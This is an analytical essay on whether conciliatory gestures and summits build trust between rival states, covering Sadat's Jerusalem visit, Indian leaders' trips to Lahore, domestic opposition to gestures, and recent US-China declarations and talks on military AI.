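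Sadat succeeded in changing Israeli opinion for a while. In *Public Opinion in Israel* (1979), Tsiyona Peled reported regular surveys of 500 to 600 Jewish adults, mostly in the larger cities. Before Sadat announced his visit, 22% called Israel's situation good or very good. Just after the visit, 55% did, and 94% believed that Egypt was interested in peace. About 88% thought the chances of peace with other Arab countries had improved.

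Most of this optimism faded. The share who thought Israel's situation was good fell to 13% in the winter after Camp David, and the share who believed Egypt wanted peace fell to 50%. By June 1979, after the treaty was signed, the share who believed Egypt wanted peace had recovered to 73%, but only 52% expected Egypt to keep its promise to confine the conflict to politics. Opposition to a Palestinian state hardly changed throughout, and stood at 88%. When Sadat returned to Israel in 1979, this time to Beersheba, Peled found no effect on opinion.

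Sadat's visit to Jerusalem showed courage and was also evidence about Egypt's military plans. Egypt had attacked Israel together with Syria in 1973, and Sadat made the trip over the objections of Syria's president, Hafez al-Assad. A leader planning another joint attack would have been very unlikely to give up his main ally. By Kydd's reasoning, Sadat's willingness to do so should have reassured Israelis more than anything he said.

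### From the Knesset to Camp David

Begin did not answer Sadat's visit with a comparable gesture. JTA's *Special Analysis the New Reality in the Mideast*, written at the time, reported that Begin wanted to think before taking the next step, even if this lost him some credit with world opinion. The Wilson Center's *An American Journalist Looks Back* says that halfway through the visit, after both men had spoken in the Knesset, either might have scowled if asked how it was going.

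In December 1977, Begin went to Ismailia, Egypt, and proposed that Israel return Sinai but keep its settlements and airfields there, and that Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza get limited self-rule. Sadat refused. In January 1978, two months after his own visit to Jerusalem, he recalled his negotiators from the city, and the talks stalled.

The visit had more influence on Israeli politics. The Oxford Research Group's *Obama in the Footsteps of Sadat* credits it with helping to inspire Peace Now, a grassroots movement. On the eve of Begin's departure for Camp David, the movement filled the streets of Tel Aviv and demanded that he return with an agreement. The memory of that crowd reportedly haunted him during the talks. The CIA (1978) reported that over 60% of Israelis in a telephone poll would support returning some of the West Bank for a deal with Egypt. Begin didn't agree to that,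 but the figure suggests that voters would have accepted substantial concessions.

President Jimmy Carter then invited both leaders to Camp David, his country retreat. Gallup's *Skepticism Mideast Peace Proved Wrong* recounts that they signed two framework agreements on September 17, 1978, after 12 days of talks, and that American officials needed six more months to help them settle the treaty. Israel agreed to leave all of Sinai, including the settlements and airfields. The United States agreed to help build two replacement airbases in southern Israel and gave both countries billions of dollars in aid. So Israel answered Sadat's gesture with a large concession, but only ten months later, in exchange for a treaty and with American financial help.

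How much credit the visit deserves depends on what would have happened without it. The social psychologist Herbert Kelman (1985), in *Overcoming the psychological barrier*, used Sadat's own phrase to analyse the peace process, but he described the psychological approach as a complement to other explanations. Both governments could gain from a deal. Sadat had faced bread riots in January 1977 and wanted American help for a failing economy. Israel could remove the strongest Arab army from any future war by returning the Sinai desert, which most Israelis regarded as less essential than the West Bank. The visit made it harder for either government to keep assuming that the other would never make a deal.

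### What watched over the Sinai

The treaty of March 1979 relied little on the good will from Sadat's 1977 visit. Israel withdrew from Sinai in stages, finishing in April 1982. Egypt could keep one division with up to 230 tanks in the western part of Sinai, but only civilian police in the strip along the border. Israel accepted limits on its forces in a much narrower strip of its own territory. The two countries had expected United Nations troops to monitor these limits, but Soviet opposition ruled that out, so in 1981 they and the United States created the Multinational Force and Observers. Its observers check both sides' forces at least twice a month, and within 48 hours if either government asks.

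Some verification was already in place before Sadat's visit in 1977. Since early 1976, American technicians had monitored part of Sinai with a network of sensors around two mountain passes, under an agreement that Israel and Egypt had signed in 1975. Israel could therefore judge Sadat partly by almost two years of observed Egyptian behaviour. More people might have agreed with Gur if a leader with no such record had made the same visit.

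Egyptian Islamists assassinated Sadat in October 1981, six months before the last Israeli troops were due to leave. Israel still completed the withdrawal on schedule, which suggests that the agreement did not depend on Israelis' trust in Sadat alone. Forty years after the visit, most Israelis still regarded the treaty as good for their security, according to the BESA Center's *Israeli Attitudes Towards Egypt 40 Years After Sadat's Visit* (2017).

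The two countries have not fought a war since, but they kept arming, largely with American weapons. Even this visit therefore did more to end their conflict than their military competition.

### Two journeys to Lahore

In *A Willingness to Talk* (1990), the conflict resolution scholar Christopher Mitchell used two examples from relations between Britain and Argentina to ask whether successful gestures have qualities in common or just happen in very favourable circumstances. He proposed some features that make a gesture more credible, but warned that a rival can miss, misread or ignore even a gesture that has them. His later book on the subject, *Gestures of Conciliation*, opens with Sadat. A 2002 review of the book praised him for studying the observable starting points of peace, when most research concentrates on how negotiations end.

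India's prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, made a gesture similar to Sadat's. On February 20, 1999, nine months after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, he crossed the border on the first run of a new bus service from Delhi to Lahore, where Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif welcomed him. He also visited the Minar-e-Pakistan, the monument to the 1940 resolution that led to Pakistan's creation. Many Pakistanis suspected that Indian nationalists like Vajpayee had never accepted their country's existence, so his visit to the monument gave Pakistan something like the recognition that Sadat had given Israel. The two governments promised to warn each other of ballistic missile tests and to continue their separate moratoriums on nuclear testing.

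Meanwhile, Pakistani soldiers were crossing the Line of Control, which divides the disputed region of Kashmir, to occupy mountain posts near Kargil that Indian troops had left for the winter. India discovered them in May. More than 500 Indian soldiers and at least hundreds of Pakistanis died in the fighting that followed, before Pakistan withdrew in July under American pressure.

Pakistan's generals had planned the operation before Vajpayee boarded the bus, and Indian troops left the high posts every winter whether or not relations were good. His visit therefore doesn't show that gestures invite attack, though it is sometimes cited as proof. It failed to stop an operation already under way. How much Sharif knew is still in dispute. He later said that the army had misled him, while General Pervez Musharraf, who commanded the army and overthrew him that October, insisted that Sharif had been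 kept informed. If Sharif was telling the truth, Vajpayee had reassured the prime minister but not the general who controlled the troops.

Some of their commitments lasted. Neither country has tested a nuclear weapon since 1998, and in 2005 they turned their promise to give notice of missile tests into a formal agreement.

Prime Minister Narendra Modi's visit was more impulsive. On December 25, 2015, on his way home from Kabul, he announced on Twitter that he would stop in Lahore to see Sharif, who was back in office. It was Sharif's birthday, and his family was celebrating a wedding. Modi stayed a few hours. He was the first Indian prime minister to visit Pakistan in almost 12 years.

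Eight days later gunmen attacked the Indian air base at Pathankot and killed seven members of the security forces. India blamed Jaish-e-Mohammed, a militant group based in Pakistan, and the two governments postponed talks between their senior diplomats. Both governments at first reacted more mildly than they had after earlier attacks. Sharif promised an investigation, and in March India let a Pakistani team visit the base, which it might not have done without the Lahore stop. But the talks never resumed. In September militants killed 19 Indian soldiers at Uri, and India said it had raided camps across the Line of Control.

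An assault on an air base presumably takes more than eight days to prepare, so Modi's stop may not have prompted the attack either, though militants who oppose any thaw have an obvious reason to strike after a friendly meeting. Both Indian visits lacked a counterpart who could carry out an agreement. Begin could get his army and, with some difficulty, his parliament to accept a withdrawal. Sharif could not guarantee the army's conduct in 1999, and his control over militants and their protectors in 2016 was doubtful. India and Pakistan also both claim Kashmir, and neither had an equivalent of Sinai, a territory it could return without giving up what it most wanted.

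On Mitchell's question, these cases suggest that a visit's effect depends on the circumstances, although three famous visits are too few to settle the matter. Vajpayee's trip was public, politically risky and hard to misread, but it accomplished little. Sadat's succeeded after officials had done preparatory work, and when each government wanted what the other could give.

### How much a visit changes opinion

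A larger sample shows that the average visit has a real but small effect on public opinion. *Does Public Diplomacy Sway Foreign Public Opinion?* (Goldsmith, Horiuchi and Matush, 2021) covers 86 visits by 15 leaders from nine major countries to 38 host countries. It uses the Gallup World Poll, which measures approval of foreign leaders in many countries. Gallup happened to be interviewing people when these visits took place, so the study could compare people interviewed in the five days before a visit began with people interviewed in the five days after, 32,456 in total. Leaders don't plan trips around Gallup's timetable, so the two groups should differ mainly in whether the visit had started.

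Approval of the visiting leader rose by 2.3 percentage points, about 41% of the amount such ratings typically move in a year. Disapproval fell by 1.4 points. The rise in approval lasted up to about 20 days, while the drop in disapproval faded sooner, which suggests that visits work better on people who had no opinion than on people who disliked the visitor.

Press coverage seems to be essential. Approval rose by three points in cases where Goldsmith and colleagues found reports of public events, such as tours or televised press conferences, but did not rise in the 17 cases where they found none. Leaders of militarily powerful countries had no clear advantage unless their countries were vastly stronger than the hosts. The results held after the researchers excluded visits that came with aid, threats or business deals.

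Most of these trips were ordinary diplomacy, and Germany's Angela Merkel alone made 15 of them. A visit by an enemy could have a much larger effect because it is more surprising, as Sadat's seems to have had, or no effect if people have already made up their minds. Even when a visit wins a foreign public's approval, it doesn't necessarily change how their government behaves. Twenty days is too short to influence a defence budget, and an autocracy's leaders may not need to care what the public thinks of a visitor.

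Meetings may also soften opinion in the visitor's own country. *Why Summit Optics May Help De-escalate Public Appetite for Conflict* (Plithides, 2021) draws on a survey experiment about the 2018 Singapore summit between President Trump and Kim Jong-un of North Korea, and concludes that such meetings with autocrats may calm public anger in democracies. That could give a leader more room to hold back. North Korea, however, kept its nuclear weapons and was testing long-range missiles again by 2022.

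### Summits and later wars

There is less evidence on what governments do after a meeting. Moyer, Meisel and colleagues (2025) introduced the first global dataset of leaders' foreign travel in *When heads of government and state (HOGS) fly*, and noted that the effects of this travel on conflict between states remain understudied.

Druckman and Wallensteen (2017), in *Summit Meetings*, made one of the few attempts to measure the effects of leaders' meetings. They counted 104 meetings between American and Soviet or Russian leaders from 1943 to 2014, and compared the number each year with the number of armed conflicts that either country was fighting. After the Cold War, years with more meetings were also years with more wars. The correlation with American wars was 0.77 before the meetings and 0.80 after them, and for Russian wars it was 0.65 before and 0.68 after. These are strong correlations,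 since 1 would be a perfect one. They concluded that wars prompted the leaders to meet, but that meeting did not reduce the wars.

This is a fairly blunt test of reassurance. The two powers never fought each other directly, so the wars counted were against other opponents. A summit might ease fears of a nuclear attack without affecting those wars. The count also gives a ten-minute conversation at a conference the same weight as days of private talks. In 1986 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev left their summit in Reykjavik without an agreement, yet officials built on the talks to reach the missile treaty of 1987. Druckman and Wallensteen left open whether summits generally lead to arms control treaties, which would matter more for a military competition than the number of wars.

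Leaders' reasons for meeting complicate any such comparison. *Cold War Tango* finds that job security influenced when American and Soviet leaders sought summits more than strategic or economic concerns did. Malis and Smith (2020) found that meeting an American president makes a foreign leader less likely to lose power. A rival that knows this has reason to treat an invitation as weaker evidence of goodwill.

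### Can leaders read each other in person?

Defenders of face-to-face diplomacy think such figures leave out what happens in the room. Marcus Holmes, a political scientist at the College of William & Mary, argues that people read each other's intentions, largely without conscious effort, from expression, tone and posture, which a letter can't convey. The University of Birmingham's *Trump and Putin should not meet face-to-face (at least not like this)* applies the idea to the security dilemma. A leader who sees that the other side is afraid, and recognises their own part in causing that fear, may be able to reassure it without giving up any security. The article still opposed the summit it discussed, so even supporters think the setting matters.

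Not every meeting produces trust. Holmes and Wheeler (2019), in *Social bonding in diplomacy*, asked why some leaders hit it off and others don't, and looked for the answer more in their interaction than in their personalities. Heimann and Kampf (2024), in *Interpersonal Commitment*, think leaders mainly want a personal commitment from their counterpart, which they can create by doing favours that leave the counterpart grateful or indebted. A counterpart who feels indebted might reciprocate even if unconvinced of the visitor's good intentions.

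Leaders often misjudge people they have met. After his first meeting with Hitler in September 1938, Neville Chamberlain wrote to his sister that Hitler "could be relied upon when he had given his word". Meetings can also make a leader look weak. Kennedy performed poorly against Khrushchev in Vienna in 1961, and many historians think the impression he made encouraged Khrushchev to send missiles to Cuba the next year.

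Experiments give little reason to trust such impressions. In 2006 the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined studies in which nearly 25,000 people tried to tell lies from truth. The participants were right 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They believed 61% of true statements and 53% of lies. If an equally accurate observer started out 30% confident that a rival was peaceful, judging its leader sincere would raise that confidence to only 33%.

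Unlike most people in those experiments, leaders have hours together and extensive background knowledge. But they have usually reached office partly by being persuasive. Yarhi-Milo's research also suggests that leaders give vivid personal impressions a lot of weight, while their intelligence services pay more attention to weapons. A leader who comes home charmed may therefore overrule analysts with better evidence.

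The talks between Egypt and Israel support both views. Ezer Weizman, Israel's defence minister, arrived at Camp David as a hawk and became an outspoken dove, partly through his rapport with Sadat, according to *Expanded Endnotes Chapter 1*, the notes to a history of Arab-Israeli negotiations. But Begin and Sadat disliked each other more the longer they talked. Carter had to negotiate with each of them separately, but they still made peace.

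## How domestic opposition limits and shapes gestures

Any leader who makes or receives a gesture has to deal with people at home as well as with the rival. In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam called this a two-level game, in which a leader bargains with a foreign counterpart and also with legislators, generals, party colleagues and voters at home, some of whom can stop the policy. Sadat could go to Jerusalem even though his foreign minister resigned over it, but Sharif could not guarantee what Pakistan's generals would do.

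Putnam called the set of agreements that would win enough support at home a "win-set". Two governments can reach a deal only if their win-sets overlap. A unilateral gesture needs no ratification, but domestic opposition can still limit what one leader can offer and what the other can answer. Suppose a president can cut missile numbers by up to 20% before the legislature steps in, while the rival's leader can persuade sceptical generals to reciprocate only if the cut is at least 30%. The rival will then not answer any cut the president can make, even if both leaders want to slow the arms race.

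Either limit can change. The president can win over opponents by giving them something else they want, which Putnam called a side payment. A gesture can also change what people in the other country will accept, as Sadat's did in Israel.

Putnam also distinguished voluntary defection, in which a government breaks its word because it gains by doing so, from involuntary defection, in which a leader makes a promise sincerely but cannot keep it. Signalling theories mostly deal with voluntary defection, but a rival who is sure that a leader is sincere may still hold back for fear that the leader cannot deliver.

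### Gestures that opponents stop

Opposition often stops a gesture before the rival hears of it. In 2016 Barack Obama considered promising that the United States would never use nuclear weapons first, but dropped the idea after cabinet members and allies objected. As a candidate, Joe Biden wrote that the sole purpose of American nuclear weapons should be to deter or answer a nuclear attack, but his administration's 2022 nuclear policy did not adopt that position. Both presidents gave way to opposition even though neither needed a vote in Congress to make such a declaration.

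Leaders usually don't attempt a gesture if they expect domestic opponents to defeat it, which is another reason the famous gestures are an unusual sample.

### What an unanswered gesture costs

Osgood told initiators to keep making gestures even when the rival doesn't respond. In *When Doves Cry*, Colaresi (2004) studied how similar behavior affects leaders' survival in office, using data on international rivalries from 1950 to 1990 to estimate leaders' risk of losing power over time. Leaders whose cooperation went unanswered were more likely to lose power than those who took a harder line.

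Leaders who lose power after a rival ignores their gesture may not have lost it because of the gesture. According to *The Relationships between Political Survival and Crisis Initiation*, doves are more likely than hawks to lose power when conditions make an international crisis likely. Rivals presumably also ignore more gestures in tense times, so tension could explain both the lack of response and the leader's loss of power. But Goldfien cites research by James Kim showing that dovish American presidents may pursue diplomacy with rivals when they are comfortably ahead in the polls. If mostly secure leaders make such gestures, the danger to an average leader is larger than the record suggests.

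In experiments reported in *The domestic consequences of international over-cooperation*, Davies and Johns (2016) found that the public particularly dislikes failed attempts at engagement. People preferred success to failure of any kind, but they had more sympathy for a leader whose tough policy failed than for one whose inducements to a rival failed. A cautious politician could conclude that offering inducements is politically riskier than taking a tough line.

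The penalty is not always decisive, however. In spring 2023 researchers asked 1,913 Americans and 1,601 Chinese citizens to imagine their countries in a trade war in 2025. In the scenario, one country lifted tariffs on $100 billion of the other's goods, and the other then lifted tariffs on $150 billion, $100 billion or $50 billion of goods, or did nothing. Respondents said whether they approved of how their own country had handled the situation.

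| What the other side did in return | Americans approving, when the US moved first | Chinese approving, when China moved first |
|---|---|---|
| Lifted tariffs on $150 billion | 77% | 76% |
| Lifted tariffs on $100 billion | 79% | 76% |
| Lifted tariffs on $50 billion | 63% | 67% |
| Nothing | 60% | 63% |

An unanswered gesture lowered approval of the initiator by 19 points in the United States and 13 in China, though most people in both countries still approved. Approval was hardly any higher when the rival made a half-sized reply than when it made none, so the initiator's public may treat a small, cautious reply as a snub.

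People in the receiving country generally wanted their government to respond. When China moved first, 72% of Americans approved of matching it and only 45% approved of doing nothing. When the United States moved first, the Chinese figures were 77% and 70%, a gap small enough to be due to chance. People in China may also hesitate to criticise their government in a survey. Tariffs are also an easy case, because the scenario described the trade war as costly to both countries, and lifting a tariff makes goods cheaper at home whatever the other side does. People might be less forgiving of an unanswered cut in missiles.

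### The hawk's advantage

Richard Nixon built his career on anti-communism and then went to Beijing in 1972. The usual explanation is that nobody could call him soft. In 1998 the economists Alex Cukierman and Mariano Tommasi turned this into a theory of what voters learn from a leader's choice. A leader has secret intelligence and expert advice, so voters look to that choice to judge whether the time is right for peace. A hawk's peace initiative is stronger evidence than a dove's, because a hawk would propose one only if the case for it were very good, while a dove likes such initiatives anyway.

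Suppose voters think there is a 40% chance that conditions favour peace. A dove would reach out to the rival 95% of the time if conditions are favourable and 60% of the time if they aren't, while a hawk would do so 40% and 5% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a dove's initiative raises the voters' estimate from 40% to 51%, and a hawk's raises it to 84%. The hawk's initiative is more persuasive because hawks so seldom reach out, in this example only 19% of the time, compared with 74% for the dove.

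Hawks may also gain votes by reaching out. In a series of survey experiments, Mattes and Weeks (*Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, 2019) found that hawks are better placed than doves to start a reconciliation. Voters had more confidence in the policy when a hawk pursued it, and they saw the hawk as a moderate. Hawks kept this advantage even when the attempt failed, so they are less exposed to the danger that Colaresi identified.

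Schultz (2005), in *The Politics of Risking Peace*, added a rival who also has to decide whether to cooperate. In his model, two governments interact twice, and voters in one country choose between a more hawkish and a more dovish party after seeing the result of the first round. When trust is low but conflict is damaging, a moderate from the hawkish party is the leader most likely to begin cooperation. Doves are better at getting the rival to cooperate in the short run, but cooperation is most likely to last when a hawk started it.

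This makes sense because hawks may win the next election and reverse a dove's gesture. When a hawk made the gesture, the alternative government is even keener on peace, so it is less likely to reverse it.

### Why a foreign hawk is harder to believe

When a hawkish leader makes a conciliatory gesture, the surprise that reassures the leader's own voters may alarm people abroad, who can suspect a trick. Researchers tested this in two survey experiments with 4,575 Americans in April and May 2021. Participants read about a future Russian leader who closes military bases in the Arctic. Some read that the leader had a reputation for preferring military solutions, and others that the leader preferred diplomacy. They then said whether the United States should close some of its own bases.

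In one experiment, the United States was the stronger power in the Arctic, and Russia closed one of its seven bases there. About 30% of respondents wanted to reciprocate if the Russian leader was a hawk, and about 46% if the leader was a dove. In the other experiment, Russia was stronger and closed one of its nine bases. About 17% wanted to reciprocate if the leader was a hawk, and less than 20% if the leader was a dove.

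The dove was more believable in both experiments. The share of participants who thought the Russian leader wanted peace was 31 points higher for a dove than for a hawk, whichever country was stronger. But when closing American bases would have left the United States further behind, participants were almost no more willing to reciprocate a dove's gesture than a hawk's. Fear of being the weaker side mattered more than doubts about the other leader's intentions.

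Average support for reciprocating rose from 18% to 44% when the stronger Russia made a larger gesture, closing seven of its nine bases. This is consistent with the theory of costly signals, though the rise may also reflect that Russia was now weaker. The larger gesture did not help a hawk catch up with a dove, although the theory suggests it should.

A hawk has an easier time at home but a harder time abroad. Goldfien (2025) argues in *To Agree or Not to Agree* that whether a hawk or a dove makes the better peacemaker depends on the political system. A democratic leader has to win over voters, so a hawk's credibility with them is valuable. An autocrat needs the public's trust much less, so a dove is free to act, and the rival gets a partner who wants a deal. The best pairing would then be a democratic hawk and an autocratic dove.

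Goldfien tests this on Reagan and Gorbachev and on Begin and Sadat. Jimmy Carter had come to fear that talking to Moscow exposed him to charges of being soft on communism, but approval of Reagan's Soviet policy surged once he began to engage with Moscow more vigorously. In July 1986, former president Nixon urged Gorbachev to deal with Reagan instead of waiting for a softer president. After Reagan's death, Gorbachev wrote that Reagan's most important quality was having "the trust of the American people".

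Gorbachev replaced the veteran foreign minister Andrei Gromyko and promoted people who shared his views, apparently without worrying about the public's reaction. By December 1987, 60% of Americans thought Gorbachev was different from earlier Soviet leaders, which made it easier for Reagan to work with him.

Both of these cases ended well, so they don't show how often the same pairing fails. A hawkish leader in a democracy may be able to win domestic support for a conciliatory policy but not want one. The pairing did fail when Reagan declined to join Gorbachev's halt to nuclear testing.

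### The safeguards that bought the test ban

Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve the Partial Test Ban Treaty, and he was unlikely to get it if the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, testified against it. In August 1963 they supported the treaty on condition that the government adopt four safeguards:

- an aggressive and continuing programme of underground nuclear tests
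- modern weapons laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists
- the ability to resume tests in the atmosphere quickly
- better means of detecting violations and following Soviet and Chinese nuclear work

Kennedy accepted all four and repeated his assurances in a letter to the Senate's leaders in September. On September 24 the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Fifteen senators would have had to change sides to defeat it, but the margin would probably have been much narrower if the Chiefs had opposed it.

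The safeguards left the ban itself intact, though they may have cancelled other kinds of restraint. The United States never tested in the atmosphere again. The second and third safeguards made the ban safer to keep. Kennedy had doubted in 1962 that a free country could keep its scientists ready to resume testing, and the government now promised to pay for the laboratories and equipment to do so. This readiness would have shortened any advantage the Soviet Union gained from a violation, so Moscow had less reason to attempt one. The fourth safeguard strengthened independent observation. The first American satellites designed to detect nuclear explosions in space went up that October, although work on them had begun years earlier.

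The first safeguard undid most of what the treaty might have done to slow weapons development. The United States carried out about 45 nuclear tests a year from 1964 to 1970, compared with 27 a year from 1953 to 1958. The Soviet Union carried out about 16 a year in the later period, so the United States was well ahead in number of tests.

The laboratories would probably have kept testing underground even without the safeguard, because the treaty allowed it. But the promise to the Chiefs made testing harder to stop later, because a president who cut back would be breaking a commitment that had helped win the Senate's consent.

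The safeguards were public, so Soviet officials could see that the United States intended to keep competing. They could also infer that the American military had accepted the treaty and that the next president would be unlikely to abandon it. A gesture that the military has agreed to offers the rival less but is more likely to last.

Later presidents made similar bargains with mixed success. Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex while seeking approval for New START, and the Senate approved the treaty 71 to 26 in December 2010. Bill Clinton attached safeguards to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, including a programme to maintain warheads without testing them, but the Senate rejected the treaty in 1999.

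### When the leader is sincere but may not last

Opposition at home can make a gesture more believable by making it politically damaging for the leader, but only if an insincere leader would face as much opposition. A leader who secretly planned to betray the rival could tell the hawks the plan, and they would then have little reason to object, or would object only for show. Public anger is better evidence of the leader's sincerity when the critics gain something real from it, such as votes or an opponent's job.

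But the opponents who make the gesture believable may also come to power and reverse it. Suppose, in a made-up example, that a bold gesture convinces a rival that there is an 80% chance the leader is sincere, but also creates a 50% chance that opponents will replace the leader and end the policy. The rival sees a 40% chance of lasting restraint. A modest gesture that leaves the rival only 50% sure of the leader's sincerity, but has a 90% chance of surviving, gives a slightly better chance of 45%.

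Opponents can create such doubts deliberately. In March 2015, during the nuclear talks with Iran, 47 Republican senators wrote an open letter to its leaders pointing out that the next president could revoke an agreement that Congress had not approved. Three years later President Trump withdrew from the agreement. South Korean presidents have also reversed their predecessors' decisions on loudspeakers, though no treaty was involved. One president removed them in 2018, the next brought them back in 2024, and Lee switched them off in 2025, so Pyongyang had good reason to expect that a later government might turn them on again.

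A rival may respond to this risk by being more generous. Joe Clare argues in *Hawks, Doves, and International Cooperation* that a dove who faces a hawkish opposition has more bargaining power, because the rival has reason to make concessions that will keep the dove in office.

Domestic opposition to a dovish leader could lead a rival either to withhold concessions or to offer them to help that leader. Offering a concession makes more sense when it can plausibly affect the next election and the rival can withdraw it if the leader loses. A trade concession often meets both conditions, while dismantling a weapons factory usually meets neither.

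### Spoilers

Some opponents use violence. In 1997 Stephen Stedman, a scholar of civil wars, called them "spoilers", people who believe that a peace threatens their power or their cause and try to wreck it. The militants who attacked Pathankot eight days after Modi's stop in Lahore fit this description, whether or not the visit prompted the attack.

Kydd and the political scientist Barbara Walter argued in 2002 that such attacks work by destroying trust between moderates. After an attack, the victims' government must decide whether its partner was unable or unwilling to stop the militants. An attack therefore does more damage when the partner looks strong.

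Suppose a government is 60% sure that its partner sincerely wants peace. If the partner has firm control over its territory, an attack might get through 10% of the time when the partner is sincere and 60% of the time when it is not. One attack then cuts the government's confidence to 20%. If the partner is weak, an attack might get through 50% of the time even when the partner is sincere, so one attack cuts confidence only to 56%.

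Kydd and Walter's main case was the peace process between Israel and the Palestinians. Yasser Arafat won the Palestinian presidential election in January 1996 and looked firmly in control. In February and March, suicide bombings killed about 60 people in Israel. Prime Minister Shimon Peres had been well ahead in the polls, but he lost the May election to Benjamin Netanyahu, a critic of the process, by about one percentage point. The bombings surely contributed, but a result that close had many other possible causes, including Arab voters' anger over an Israeli military operation in Lebanon that April.

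An initiator can prepare for this by warning the public that extremists will try to wreck the policy, and a partner can help by arresting suspects quickly. Osgood's advice to carry on regardless is hardest to follow here, because a government that keeps making concessions after a bombing seems to reward the bombers.

### Opponents inside authoritarian states

Khrushchev's experience suggests that autocrats have less freedom to make gestures than they appear to. In January 1960 he announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by a third, or 1.2 million men, and asked for nothing in return. About 250,000 officers stood to lose their careers, and many resented it. He suspended the cuts in July 1961 and announced a large rise in military spending. The Berlin crisis was at its height, so it is hard to tell how much he was yielding to his generals and how much he was responding to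 the Americans. His colleagues removed him from power three years later, mainly for reasons other than the cuts.

Goldfien accepts that some dictators answer to a circle of powerful officials, but thinks this gives hawks no special advantage, because those officials know enough about foreign affairs to judge whether peace is wise without relying on a leader's reputation. That seems right about persuasion. But a general may understand that a cut in tanks is good for the country and still oppose it because the tanks are under his command. A dictator has to get rid of such an opponent or give him something in return, much as Kennedy had to satisfy the Joint Chiefs.

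*Sources of Leader Support and Interstate Rivalry* (2018) argues that a change in which groups support a leader can help end a rivalry, even without a change of regime, because some groups benefit from the rivalry and others are harmed by it. A gesture that follows such a change may get credit for an improvement in relations that the new supporters would have brought about anyway.

These claims about dictatorships rest on less evidence than the work on democracies. Officials who object to a dictator's policy rarely do so in public, and the records of their arguments may stay closed for decades. Outsiders mostly learn about the opponents who lost their posts or attempted a coup.

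### Reforms at home as a first step abroad

Many of a government's domestic actions have little to do with its rival, so they may be a good way to begin building trust. In a recent extension of Kydd's model, most of the gains and losses from freeing political prisoners or relaxing censorship fall on the country that does it, while the result of cutting weapons depends heavily on whether the rival cuts too.

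Let β (beta) be the share of the payoff that does not depend on the rival, from 0 to 1. Mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0. A government that cooperates with a defector loses k, and L is what a security-seeker gets by defecting against a cooperator. Now take the worst case, in which the security-seeker is certain that its rival will defect. Cooperating brings it β − (1 − β)k, and defecting brings it βL. It will therefore take the first step anyway if

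β > k / (1 + k − L)

If k is 0.9 and L is −0.1, the threshold is 0.45. So when nearly half the payoff from a reform does not depend on the rival, a security-seeking government will carry it out no matter how little it trusts that rival. The step can also be as large as the government likes, which removes the Goldilocks problem that makes the size of Kydd's opening steps hard to judge when trust is low.

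The rival learns something from a reform only if a government that wanted to exploit the rival would dislike that reform. Domestic reforms are less closely tied to a government's intentions toward its rival than tanks are to invasion. A ruler might free the press to expose corrupt officials, then use the stronger economy that results to build more missiles.

Gorbachev's early years fit the argument fairly well. In December 1986 he let the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov return from internal exile, and over the next two years he let many more Soviet Jews emigrate and allowed the press to print previously forbidden material. Secretary of State George Shultz recalled that Sakharov's release impressed some of Gorbachev's severest critics. The release came a year before the two countries signed their treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which Kydd treats as the first important costly signal.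 However, Gorbachev was also making concessions in the missile talks at the time, and it isn't possible to say whether those or his domestic reforms did more to change American minds.

Illiberal domestic reforms can also reassure another government. After General Park Chung-hee took power in South Korea in 1961, American officials worried about his past links to communists. He reassured them by cracking down on communists at home, and President Kennedy received him in Washington that November. But South Korea was an ally that depended on the United States, so the case is better evidence about patrons and clients than about rivals.

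A leader who makes reforms at home avoids exploitation by the rival but is still exposed to domestic opponents. Soviet officials tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991, the day before he was due to sign a treaty giving the Soviet republics more power. They were trying to stop his domestic changes, but the coup attempt also put his policy towards the West at risk.

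## Have declarations and summits reduced AI competition between governments?

Governments began making formal promises about military AI in 2023. Most of them concern how a government will use AI, and hardly any concern how fast it will develop more capable systems.

### Early promises about weapons

In February 2023 the US State Department launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and published the final text that November. A state that endorses the declaration commits to ten measures, including reviewing whether its military AI complies with international law, having senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, testing systems throughout their working lives, and being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

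The declaration is not legally binding and provides for no inspections. It calls for auditable design methods, but each country's own defence staff do the auditing, so a rival learns only that a government has endorsed it. By the end of 2024, 58 states had done so, most of them American allies and partners. China and Russia had not. In February 2026, 35 countries at a conference in Spain endorsed further principles on military AI. China again did not endorse them, and neither did the United States.

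An early version of the declaration also asked states to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons decisions, but the final text omitted this. In Lima on November 16, 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not define control or set up any way to verify it, and satellite images cannot show what software runs in a command bunker. Both sides could still use AI to interpret warnings of an attack or recommend targets, and an error in either task could mislead the human who decides.

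The promise required little of either government, since neither had shown any wish to let a machine launch its missiles. The promise had no visible effect on the wider competition. On December 2, just over two weeks after the Lima meeting, the United States restricted sales to China of the fast memory that AI chips need and put trade limits on 140 more organisations. The next day China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and weapons. Neither step broke the promise, which did not cover chips or minerals.

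### Xi's visit to Washington

When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" that would help keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Relations were poor. China had blocked Meta's purchase of an AI product with Chinese founders, and Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists several American moves against China around the trip, including a White House memo that accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" theft of American AI. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) notes that by September nobody had signed anything on AI, and the chips that Washington had licensed for sale to China were still not moving.

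The first session of the AI talks took place that month during a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng led the session. They already met regularly to discuss trade, which made an AI session easy to add, but neither has authority over his country's armed forces.

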